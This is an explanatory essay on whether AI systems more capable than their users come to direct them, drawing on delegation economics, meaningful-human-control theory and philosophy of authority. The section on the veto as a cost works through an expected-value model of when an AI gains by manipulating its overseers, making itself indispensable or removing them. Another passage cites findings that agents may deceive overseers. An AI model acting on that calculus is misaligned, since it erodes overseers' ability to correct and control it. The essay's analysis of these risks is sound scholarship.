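# Would AI systems smarter than their users end up directing them?

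## What it means for a system to direct its user

Delegation means handing a task or decision to someone or something else while keeping the formal right to take it back. Patients delegate to doctors and shareholders to managers, and people now delegate a good deal to AI systems. Some of these systems are advisers, which make recommendations and leave others to act. Others are AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A system's user is the person it works for. Because the system often knows more about the task than the user does, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether the user stays in charge after delegating, or whether the system comes to direct the user.

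"Smarter than the user" can mean better than the user at a particular task, as a pocket calculator is at long division, or better at nearly everything. In late 2026, AI systems fit the narrow meaning for many users and tasks. Agents, for example, often finish software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. AI systems do not yet beat the best human experts at nearly everything, but they are already better than ordinary users at answering most of the questions those users are likely to ask outside their own occupations. Such use is common. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

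*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a plain example of a system directing its user. A driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. The driver's goals never changed, and the driver was free to ignore the advice at every junction.

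The evidence that real drivers end up like this is suggestive but rather weak. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies. People who used satellite navigation more knew their surroundings somewhat less well (a correlation of −0.18) and rated their own sense of direction lower (−0.25), but there was no clear link between GPS use and success at finding the way. The reviewers judged 69% of the studies to be at moderate to high risk of bias. These correlations could also arise because people who get lost easily buy the device. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tried to rule that out. They tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes but retested only 13 of them about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in between showed a steeper decline in spatial memory.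 Feeling that they had a poor sense of direction did not explain why heavy users had turned to GPS.

### The parts of a decision

The driver may have lost some control, but still chooses the destination. A decision involves setting the aim, choosing which options to consider, picking one, carrying it out, and checking the result. Each of these parts may pass to the system or stay with the user. It also matters whether the user can take the task back, in practice as well as in principle.

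Researchers studying firms and researchers studying automation have divided decisions into similar steps. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) listed initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation and monitoring. They argued that large organisations typically let the same people initiate and implement decisions but give ratification and monitoring to others, because managers who do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions could otherwise depart from the owners' interests. For automation, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) listed information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action, and proposed that designers could automate each to a different degree. Their list covers the early stage, finding and interpreting the facts, in more detail. Neither list includes setting the aim or taking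 the task back, and the driver's case depends on both.

A driver using navigation software sets the destination. The software finds the possible routes, ranks them and in effect picks one, which the driver then follows. The driver can check that the car has arrived, but can no longer tell whether there was a better route. The driver could take the task back just by switching off the screen, but would then be lost.

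People tend to distinguish between doing and deciding when asked what they would like to hand over to AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked adults who had used AI before about 45 possible uses of AI agents across nine areas of life. In their open-ended answers, respondents often favoured letting the agent do much of the work while a person kept oversight or the final say.

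### Formal authority and effective control

A person can have the final say over a decision without controlling it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In a company, for example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose, even though each level could say no to the one below. Their economic model centers on a boss who knows little about a proposal. She will usually approve it if the subordinate's aims are close enough to hers, because her own pick would probably be worse. A boss with too much to oversee approves many projects that she would have rejected if she had had time to examine them.

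The debate over autonomous weapons led to a similar conclusion. Governments and campaigners had asked that a human stay "in the loop". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) replied in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that this does not guarantee control, since the person may lack the information or options needed to affect what matters. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds that a supervisor may be unable to intervene usefully in a system whose speed and scale far exceed human capacities.

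People can approve an adviser's suggestions sincerely and without rushing, yet too late to prevent the adviser from influencing them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though they had final approval of the text.

### A test for who directs whom

Effective control belongs to the party whose aims and judgements actually determine the outcome. To find that party, one can ask two questions about each part of a decision:

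- **The aim question.** If the user's aims changed, would the outcome change to match?
- **The lean question.** If the system's lean changed while the user's aims stayed the same, would the outcome change? A lean is a tendency to favour one of several defensible options.

The user is directing when the outcome depends on the user's aims and not on the system's own leanings. When the reverse is true, the system is directing. Very often the outcome depends on both, and then the user has set the general direction and the system has decided what the user left open. The outcome can also depend on neither, for instance where the law allows only one course.

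The aim question is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call "tracking". On their account, a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant human reasons, meaning that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. (They also require that the outcome be traceable to at least one responsible human.) *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts this with classic control engineering, which looks at the causal link between operator and machine. By the tracking standard, a passenger who touches nothing may have control that a driver with both hands on the wheel lacks.

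We need to ask about hypothetical changes because a user's satisfaction with a result does not show why the system chose it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error. It was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A satisfied user is like someone who has seen only the classifier's correct results. The navigation software may have chosen the coast road because the driver likes the sea or because a restaurant on that road pays for traffic, and on a sunny day the driver would see the same route either way.

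The tracking condition is looser than the aim question because the reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers, programmers or legislators, and need not be the user's. Software that faithfully served its maker's commercial aims could therefore count as under human control even if its user had very little control over it. So a "yes" to the lean question shows that the user has lost some control, but not that the machine has it, because the lean may be the developer's policy.

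The lean question is related to Oberman's definition of an adviser's power, which is how far its messages could move events from the course the person would have followed without advice. The same paper defines the person's own power as what they can still guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says. Both definitions concern what could happen, so a benevolent adviser that never misuses its position still has power over the person it advises.

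*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines disempowerment by what actually happens to a person, such that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars once one has GPS does not count, and neither does deference as such. By that standard the driver who arrives where they meant to go has lost nothing, though by Oberman's they are weaker than a year ago. The two standards differ on whether an unused ability to do otherwise matters. It seems to matter for the question of who directs whom, because a driver who can no longer tell a good route from a bad one will follow the software however its bias changes.

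Nobody can rerun a decision and change only the system's leaning, but users can approximate that test. They can state a different aim and see whether the advice changes, or give two systems the same request and see whether their answers differ.

### From the calculator to the AI agent

The table shows who decides each part in four cases. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes the kind of AI agent in the last column, one that makes the plan itself and consults its user along the way.

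| Part of the decision | Calculator | Doctor | Chief of staff | AI agent that plans and consults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | User | Patient, though the doctor often fills in the trade-offs | Minister | User, perhaps in one sentence |
| Choosing the options | User | Doctor | Chief of staff | Agent, with changes the user asks for |
| Picking one | Nothing left open | Patient, usually on the doctor's advice | Minister, from a short list | Agent, except where it consults |
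| Carrying it out | Calculator | Doctor | Chief of staff and officials | Agent |
| Checking the result | User, by a rough estimate | Patient in part, or another doctor | Minister, largely through reports | User, as far as they can follow the work |
| Taking the task back | Easy, with pencil and paper | Patient can change doctors but not do without one | Minister can dismiss, and loses what the aide knew | User can pause it, but may be unable to do the work |

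Superior ability is not enough for a system to direct its user; the task must also leave choices open. A calculator is far better than its user at arithmetic but does not direct them, because a sum has one right answer and there is no choice that a bias in the calculator could decide. A faulty calculator would change the outcome, but that is an error, and the user can catch it with a second calculator.

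Suppose a violinist cares more about keeping the use of her hands than about a small gain in life expectancy. A good doctor who knows this will recommend a treatment that protects her hands, so the outcome reflects her aims, provided somebody asked about them. When the evidence supports either surgery or waiting, the outcome also depends on which one the doctor prefers. A chief of staff influences a minister less visibly, by choosing which papers reach the minister's desk. The minister signs everything and may never learn what was left out.

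Whoever builds an AI agent partly decides how work is divided between the agent and its user. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, is a design decision separate from capability. They describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They compare the roles using the same model, tools and request, in which the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report when asked. A collaborator edits a plan drafted by the agent, does some of the work, and can take over at any moment. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research and asks for the user's preferences. The user can pause it and request changes,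 but may have no way to take control directly.

By the same test, the user directs the topic in that last arrangement, since the report will be about Germany if the user asks about Germany instead. But if the agent leans towards industry forecasts over labour statistics, the conclusions may shift as well, and a user who has not read the literature will probably not notice. The agent's lean therefore has a large part in what the user comes to believe about the topic.

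### Three answers

People who ask whether AI systems will end up directing their users tend to give one of three answers. These correspond roughly to seeing AI as a tool, a competitor or a collaborator, three views that *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) distinguishes.

Margaryan argues that the user stays in charge because agency requires forethought, intention and self-reflection, which machines lack, so a person with an AI system is a person using a tool. The same idea is a design rule in aviation, where a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) standard requires the user to be in control of the system, "with the automation playing a subservient role". But the standard describes what designers should achieve, and it would be unnecessary if automation stayed subservient without their effort. The argument from agency also overlooks that software can direct people without having intentions.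 Navigation software has none, but its bias toward some routes still determines which one the user takes. Margaryan herself warns that people may come to depend on the logic built into their tools.

Others expect the system to take over. Margaryan quotes the historian Yuval Harari, who describes AI as an agent that can make decisions by itself and could take power away from people. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis describes a similar outcome, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state rather than seizing power suddenly. Margaryan, following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, replies that agency in this picture actually passes to those who design and control the machines. That may well be right about today's systems, but the user has lost control either way.

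The remaining answer is that the question is badly posed because user and system form one unit. In 1960 the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider imagined a symbiosis in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. Later the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend into the tools it uses. If the assistant is part of how the driver thinks, asking which of them directs the other looks like asking whether a person is directed by their own memory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept much of this premise but still ask the question. They treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which a person decides, and ask whether that mechanism responds to the person's reasons. The theory of responsibility they build on also requires the mechanism to be the person's own. This rules out brainwashing and subliminal persuasion,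 even though both operate within one person's mind.

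## Does greater intelligence bring control?

A machine that outdid people at nearly everything would, unlike a calculator, handle questions with several defensible answers. For more than 150 years, some writers have expected such machines to end up in charge. Critics reply that people often give orders to others who are smarter than they are.

### The argument from superior intelligence

The novelist Samuel Butler made an early version of the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to *The Press*, a New Zealand newspaper. He wrote that machines were developing much faster than animals and plants, and that people were giving them powers of self-regulation that would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. He thought people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people well, since they would still need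 people to feed, repair and build them.

Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains a treatise predicting that machines will gain control over people without a fight, because most people will accept anything that gives them better food and clothing more cheaply, and each step will be too small to alarm them. The treatise's fictional writer fears how fast machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants people to stop this progress while they still can. Machines would have to be useful and hard to give up for the prediction to come true, but they would hardly need to be intelligent, since a society could come to depend on steam engines in the same way.

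Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's prediction on BBC radio in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. *Irony with a Point*, a 2023 study of these remarks, argues that Turing was ironic but had a serious point.

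The best-known recent version of this argument comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he said there are not many examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. The only good one he knew was a baby controlling its mother, and even there the difference in intelligence is small and evolution "had to put a lot of work" into the arrangement. He called people crazy if they were sure that machines will take over, or sure that all will be well. A year later he told Zhao (2025) that developers should try to build superintelligent systems that care about people as a mother cares for her infant.

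Much of the support for Hinton's generalisation comes from comparisons between species. People control horses, but horses did not design people, do not train them and could never switch them off. Such comparisons are therefore weak evidence about machines that people build. The baby is also an odd example of control, because its mother acts on its behalf but it directs very little. A crying baby gets fed, so the mother does respond to its needs, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and who looks after it. If she changed her mind about these things, the baby's life would change too.

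### Leaders with cleverer staff

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the argument confuses intelligence with dominance. In a social media post that The Decoder reported, he pointed out that the smartest people do not generally rule the rest. He attributes the urge to dominate to our evolution as a social species with a hierarchy. By his account, chimpanzees and wolves have it too, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, do not, and machines would lack it unless somebody built it in. At a summit in India, in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), LeCun predicted that everyone will manage a staff of intelligent machines that "do our bidding", much as politicians and professors already work with people smarter than themselves.

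These examples show that the most intelligent party doesn't always hold the highest rank. But rank is formal authority, and a minister can have plenty of it while the chief of staff makes most of the decisions. LeCun also assumes that designers will manage to build machines that don't want to take over. Human leaders never had to solve that problem from scratch, because their staff are people with familiar motives and abilities similar to their own.

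Hinton's side also has a gap, because machines could gain power without people losing any that matters to them. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and assigns the positions. The players consent to the coach's power and it makes them better at what they do, so it would be strange to call them disempowered. Bales distinguishes this from cases in which AI systems dominate people illegitimately, take away their capacity to build good lives, or leave humanity with no influence over the course of civilisation. The most radical of these losses would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and Bales thinks the case for expecting this is speculative.

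### How much the leader really decides

A 1997 economic model by Aghion and Tirole helps examine LeCun's analogy more closely. In it, a principal (the person who delegates) and her subordinate face several projects that seem identical at first. At least one would turn out very badly, so neither wants to choose blindly. Each studies the projects and learns either everything that matters about them or nothing. The principal learns everything with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e.

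If the principal knows the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate knows them, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. If neither knows them, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that she knows the facts and e is the probability that he does.

In the following example, control depends more on what the principal knows than on how far the subordinate surpasses her. Suppose she knows the facts with probability E = 0.7 and he knows them with probability e = 0.9. He then decides 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of the time, so she is usually in control even though he is more likely to know the facts. If she is busier and E is only 0.2, he decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, although he is no better informed. Giving him perfect knowledge in the original case would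 raise his share only from 27% to 30%, because he decides only when she doesn't know the facts.

The more interests the principal and subordinate share, the less she loses when he decides. Aghion and Tirole represent shared interests by a number α (alpha) between 0 and 1. On average, the subordinate's favourite project is worth α times as much to the principal as her own favourite. Her expected gain, as a fraction of the best possible result and before the cost of studying the projects, is E + (1 − E)eα.

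| | Principal decides | Subordinate decides | Nothing goes ahead | Her gain if α = 0.9 | Her gain if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.7, e = 0.9 | 70% | 27% | 3% | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The busy principal does almost as well as the well-informed one when interests are close, but being busy nearly halves her gain when they are not. A professor whose brilliant students want the same discoveries has a high α, which may be why LeCun finds the arrangement unthreatening even though the students make most of the decisions.

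So far E has been fixed, but the principal chooses how hard to study, and a better subordinate gives her less reason to do so. If she stays ignorant, she still gets a fraction α of her best result whenever he is informed, so learning the facts improves her expected result by only 1 − αe. With α = 0.9, that is 0.55 when e = 0.5 but 0.19 when e = 0.9. The more able and trustworthy the subordinate, the less she studies and the more he decides. The driver who stopped checking the assistant's directions lost control in much this way. This seems to be the most plausible route from superior intelligence to control, and it does not require the subordinate to be ambitious.

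A more capable subordinate may also have less reason to share what he knows. Suppose he could tell the principal something that would make the projects easier for her to study. If she learns the facts, she will choose her own favourite. If she does not, he gets his own favourite as long as he is informed, which happens with probability e. If her favourite is worth 70% as much to him as his own, he therefore gains by telling her when e = 0.5 and loses when e = 0.9.

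An uninformed principal can still protect herself if she can verify the evidence her subordinate brings her. She can refuse to approve a project until he shows that it would not harm her. She could verify a computer-checked mathematical proof, for example, but not a hunch about the stock market.

The model was built for people, and some of it may not apply to AI. Human subordinates put in more effort when the principal is less likely to overrule them, so the principal sometimes gains by interfering less. AI systems presumably need no such encouragement. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a principal who can give a decision either to a person or to an AI system whose choices are closer to her own wishes. She becomes more likely to let the person decide when she needs that person to work at finding the facts,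 so authority does not always go to the party that would use it best.

### Whether cleverer subordinates take more

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can reduce the principal's gain, but she is never worse off than she would be without him. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, fears that AI systems could leave people much worse off. In 2019 he described scenarios in which such systems gradually gain influence while the usual measures of performance still look good. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that these scenarios describe an ordinary agency problem made implausibly large.

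Subordinates whom nobody can monitor perfectly earn agency rents, which are gains beyond what it would take to get them to do the job. Hanson expects these rents to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If a steward skims 10% from an estate that yields 100, the owner keeps 90. A cleverer steward who raises the yield to 1,000 and still skims 10% leaves the owner 900. The owner would end up worse off than before only if the cleverer steward skimmed more than 91%, and Hanson sees no reason to expect that.

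Hanson also imagined a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers, and doubted that the child would do worse with more capable ones. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that Hanson's argument relies on institutions or rivals that can catch and punish a disloyal minister. Without them, a minister could take the throne instead of just skimming. A commenter on the post suggested checking whether advisers deposed child monarchs more often than adult ones. That would be worth knowing, but the gap in intelligence between a child and a minister is probably much smaller than the one that worries Hinton.

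Research on agency problems does little to settle the dispute. Its models rarely include a subordinate more intelligent than the principal, and slight changes in their assumptions can change the results substantially. They also tend to assume that someone will enforce the contract, which Armstrong questions. Competition between subordinates should reduce agency rents, though a principal who cannot tell good work from bad will benefit less.

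Some evidence suggests that AI agents can have interests of their own in the relevant sense. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the economic framework applies to delegated AI systems when they know things the principal does not and have conflicting goals. It cites research suggesting that agents built on language models may disclose information selectively, or deceive their overseers, when their objectives conflict with the principal's. Such behaviour could produce agency rents, but this evidence does not show whether the rents would grow faster than the benefits, which is the point Hanson and Christiano dispute.

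### What keeps human advisers in check

Armstrong's reply makes a good deal depend on the checks that surround human advisers, and some of these work better on AI than others.

A minister who distrusts one adviser can ask a rival, who may be glad to point out the first one's mistakes. This check also works fairly well with AI systems, because a user can put the same question to several of them in minutes, for much less than a second lawyer would charge. The comparison is less useful if the systems share a bias, as two copies of the same model will, and a user who knows little about the subject may notice that the answers differ without being able to tell which is better.

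Dismissal is easier with AI in one respect, since users can drop a chatbot without notice or severance pay. The threat of dismissal gives the developer a reason to keep users happy, though it is less clear that the system itself has anything to lose. The threat also works only while a replacement is available. A firm that has let an AI agent run its accounts for five years may find it as hard to replace as a chief of staff who is the only person who knows where everything is.

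The law has less control over AI systems than over human advisers. Courts can fine a human adviser, take away a licence or impose a prison sentence, but with AI they have to act against the companies and people who build or use the system. Law and custom also fill the gaps in vague instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* compares giving an AI system the right objective to writing an employment contract, which can never cover every situation. An employee told to "cut costs" understands that this does not include tax fraud. A system trained on human writing will pick up many such unwritten terms, but it may know a rule without having a reason to follow it.

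Of the limits on human advisers, those that all people share apply least to AI systems. A brilliant aide has to sleep, can work for only a few people at once and will eventually retire. An AI system can run in many copies and produce work faster than anyone can read it, and, as Turing noted, it does not die. Like a human adviser, though, an AI system still depends on people, who supply its electricity and hardware. Butler expected this dependence to protect humanity, but the dependence would weaken if machines learned to maintain and build themselves.

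### The veto as a cost

LeCun claims that machines would need a drive to dominate, but Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even without such a drive, people's power to stop a system is a disadvantage to it under almost any goal. A goal that takes time can fail if somebody switches the system off, or changes the goal, before the work is done. Clark measures this disadvantage as the probability of an intervention multiplied by the average loss it would cause. If complete success is worth 100 to the system, and people have a 5% chance of making an intervention that would reduce that value by 80, the expected loss is 0.05 × 80 = 4, whether the system is designing bridges or compiling a dictionary.

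Clark has not shown that the system will do anything about it. It could simply comply and bear the cost. It could also make itself indispensable, influence people so that they intervene less often, or remove them. Compared with complying, each of these gains the system

qΔ − c − p(d′ − d),

where q is the chance that the attempt works, Δ is the part of the veto's cost that it recovers and c is the cost of trying. The last term covers the risk of getting caught: p is the chance of provoking an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, d′ is the loss from that intervention and d is the ordinary cost of the veto, here 4.

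Suppose a campaign to influence the overseers has a 50% chance of recovering 2 of those 4 points, uses resources worth 0.3 points, and has a 1% chance of provoking an intervention that would lose the system 80. Its expected gain is 1 − 0.3 − 0.76 = −0.06, so the system does slightly better by complying. If the chance of provoking an intervention is 0.5%, the expected gain is 0.32 and the campaign is worthwhile. Removing people would recover all 4 points but lose everything they supply. If that is worth 30 points, the system would end up 26 points worse off even if removing them took no resources and was certain to succeed. These figures are illustrative, and Clark stresses that nobody can currently measure the real ones.

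Clark applies the same reasoning to employees and companies, which almost never try to overthrow the people they answer to but do make themselves hard to replace, lobby their regulators and withhold useful information. This ought to trouble LeCun, because an AI staff that behaved like a human one might do the same.

Giving the system a benevolent goal would help only in part. A system whose goal is human flourishing cannot achieve it by eliminating people, but it might still have reason to avoid oversight. If its goal adds up everyone's welfare, and manipulating the overseers harms only the overseers, that harm will be a tiny part of the total. Clark puts their number at roughly 20,000 out of 8.1 billion people, or about 2.5 in a million. The conclusion depends on what counts as welfare. If living under a power that nobody can hold to account is itself bad for people, then manipulating a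 few overseers harms everyone, and a benevolent system has a strong reason not to do it.

A system can also make intervention less likely by behaving well and letting people see that it does. Clark calls this trust and contrasts it with capture, in which the system makes people less informed or less able to act together. Both make people less likely to use their veto, so a system's interest in avoiding a veto is not in itself a sign of danger.

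The argument's most doubtful assumption is that the system sees no benefit in correction. A system that expects to make mistakes, or is unsure what people want from it, can benefit when they step in. If interventions saved it from errors worth 5 points in the example above, it would be better off with the veto than without it. Clark accepts this, and also that researchers disagree about how common systems with such settled goals are. Nobody has tested whether AI systems regard their own execution as beyond correction. The argument also does not cover systems that have no preference between some outcomes, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building for this reason. LeCun's obedient staff member would thus need not only to lack a drive to dominate, but also to see some use in being overruled, or at least not mind it.

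## When following better advice is a loss of self-rule

An AI system might not seek power but still be better than its user at making the user's decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who follows such a system still governs their own life.

Ruth, an imaginary 22-year-old chemistry graduate, tells an AI system about her grades, her savings and what she enjoys, and asks it to choose a career for her. It picks hospital pharmacy, and she trains for that without looking into anything else. Left to herself, she would have tried journalism, which would have suited her less. Ten years later she is good at her job and likes it, so the choice served her aims, but she did not make it herself.

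### Authority as a service

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that rational people have a duty to judge right and wrong for themselves every time they act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004). In his view, someone who obeys an order because of who gave it, whatever its merits, breaks that duty. He concluded that no state has legitimate authority.

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended a more permissive view, which he called the service conception. It holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working out on their own what to do. The directives should also be based on those reasons. For example, people already have reason to pay a fair share towards public services, and a good tax authority tells them how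 much that is.

Raz also held that a directive replaces a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, quotes his remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". Giving up the decision can be worthwhile, even if it sounds like a serious loss, because it can lead to better choices. Suppose Ruth faces many choices between two options. Alone, she would pick the better option 60% of the time, while the system picks it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 44% of the choices, and the system will be right in 32 of every 44 disagreements. If Ruth always follows it, she will be right 80% of the time. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right only 70% of the time.

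Critics object that ignoring the facts of a particular case cannot be rational. Raz replied that people should watch for clear mistakes and otherwise follow the directive. In the example, Ruth would be right and the system wrong in 12% of all choices. If she could spot a quarter of those mistakes without raising false alarms, she would be right 83% of the time. So even on Raz's view, the ability to recognise a bad answer is worth keeping.

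Raz was writing about practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, whereas a doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something. Most AI advice starts out like the diagnosis, but Ruth treated the system's answer as settling what she would do. Raz's test also has to be applied separately to each person and subject. A system could pass it for a novice investor but not for a fund manager, or for Ruth's tax return but not for her friendships.

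It is less clear whether Ruth needs to know that the system passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies to Wolff. The first is that Ruth stays autonomous because she has judged for herself that she will do better by following the system. The second is that she doesn't need to have made that judgement, as long as following the system reliably leads her to act on good reasons. The first reply would not cover people who drift into dependence, like the driver who gradually stopped checking the directions. The judgement it requires would also be hard for Ruth to make, since it would take decades to find out how well a system chooses careers.

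### Choices that people should make themselves

Raz accepted that better results do not always justify deference, because it sometimes matters more that people act on their own understanding than that they act well. Even if government psychologists could choose better friends for someone than that person would, people should still choose their own friends. The same may be true of choosing a present for a parent.

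Choosing a career seems to belong with these cases, at least in part. It determines how someone will spend much of their life, and people often learn what they care about by making such choices. But Raz's exception gives no way to weigh the value of choosing for oneself against the value of choosing well. If Ruth had been about to borrow heavily for a worthless qualification, many people would think she should take the advice. They might think she should have decided for herself if the choice was between two decent careers, even if she ended up with a somewhat worse job.

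Raz's test is also harder to apply when both careers are good, because it compares how well Ruth would act on reasons she already has. Some of her reasons for being a pharmacist, such as her skills and her loyalty to colleagues, exist only because she became one, and journalism would have given her different reasons. Her reasons at 22 may not have favoured either career, in which case the system could not have known better than she did which to choose.

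Stephen Darwall objected that Raz's test gives authority to too many people. A client might make more money by following a financial adviser's instructions, but it would be odd to say that the client has a duty to obey or that the adviser may demand obedience. Raz could reply that the adviser only makes conditional recommendations, because clients are free not to pursue wealth. This distinction is useful for thinking about AI advisers. An AI that tells Ruth "if you want a secure job in science, consider pharmacy" leaves the aim to her, while one that tells her "become a pharmacist" decides much of it for her.

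The political philosopher Thomas Christiano raises a more awkward case, adapted from an example by Bernard Williams. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it worse than anyone else they might appoint, which would slow production. George serves his own aims best by doing what the Nazis tell him, so by Raz's test they seem to have authority over him. Nathan Adams proposes repairing the test by also requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that its power brings. *The Role of Authority* makes the broader objection that being able to do what an authority does is not enough to have authority.

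George benefits by luck, because the Nazis do not care about his reasons. Ruth could also benefit by luck from a system built to fill places on pharmacy courses, if pharmacy suited her. She would then learn little from her good result about whether to follow the system again.

### The kind master

Philip Pettit, a leading defender of republicanism in political philosophy, would worry about Ruth's position even if the system cared about her reasons. He holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes his definition that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere on an arbitrary basis in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as they see them.

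On Pettit's view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could start tomorrow. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) compares this to a bridled horse whose rider lets it go where it likes. On the rival theory of negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want. Pettit thinks citizens can still be free under a government's power if they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, remove it.

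Sparrow applies this to a superintelligent system that is friendly to humanity. People could not resist it if it turned against them, so they would live at its mercy, like pets with a kind owner. He thinks this would be true even if the system were certain never to want to harm them. To leave people free, it would have to be unable to act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that designers could impose such a limit, and warns that making a system's motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake it made about people's interests. He concludes that there is strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

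Luck replies that the same argument would count against God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in people's choices, and they could neither control this nor ever remove God from power. Anyone who agrees with Sparrow's reasoning should hope that God does not exist, which many people would find hard to accept. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Luck argues that losing freedom need not be bad if the powerful agent gives people as much freedom as it can while still being able to interfere for the right reasons.

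A republican could accept the conclusion about God. The comparison also greatly favors AI, because the God in Luck's argument is good by definition. People would have to find out whether an AI system was good, and a system much smarter than they are might be able to mislead them about that.

Ruth's system has much less power than Sparrow's superintelligence, because she can ignore it. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, but honest advice is not interference. So the system dominates Ruth only if it or someone who controls it could mislead her and get away with it.

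On this view, whether Ruth is free when her adviser is always right and never checked depends on why nobody checks it. If she could easily ask a careers officer or a second system but has never had a reason to, she has some control over the adviser and may be perfectly free. But if neither she nor anyone else could tell good advice from bad for her, a perfect record would not make her free, because only the goodwill of whoever controls the adviser would protect her. Oberman's formal measure of an adviser's power, which counts what the adviser could do, builds on this idea.

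Pettit also requires that a dominating party be able to interfere intentionally. People who doubt that AI systems have intentions can still apply his account to Ruth, because the company that runs the system has intentions. The company could retrain the system overnight to favour employers who pay.

Courts, licensing boards and rival experts could protect Ruth from a bad AI adviser even if she can't check its advice herself, as they protect patients who can't judge a surgeon's work. Without such checks, Pettit's account has the uncomfortable implication that Ruth would be freer with a mediocre adviser she can check than with an excellent one she can't. It leaves open how much worse her career could be before the extra freedom stopped being worth it.

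### The adviser as part of the mind

Raz and Pettit both treat an adviser as separate from the person it advises. But the adviser may not be separate if, as Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued, a mind can extend into its tools. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. The notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers thought that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up.

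Clark and Chalmers thought that only some tools qualify. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, although they were unsure whether this was necessary. They allowed that another person, such as one's accountant, could sometimes serve the same purpose as the notebook.

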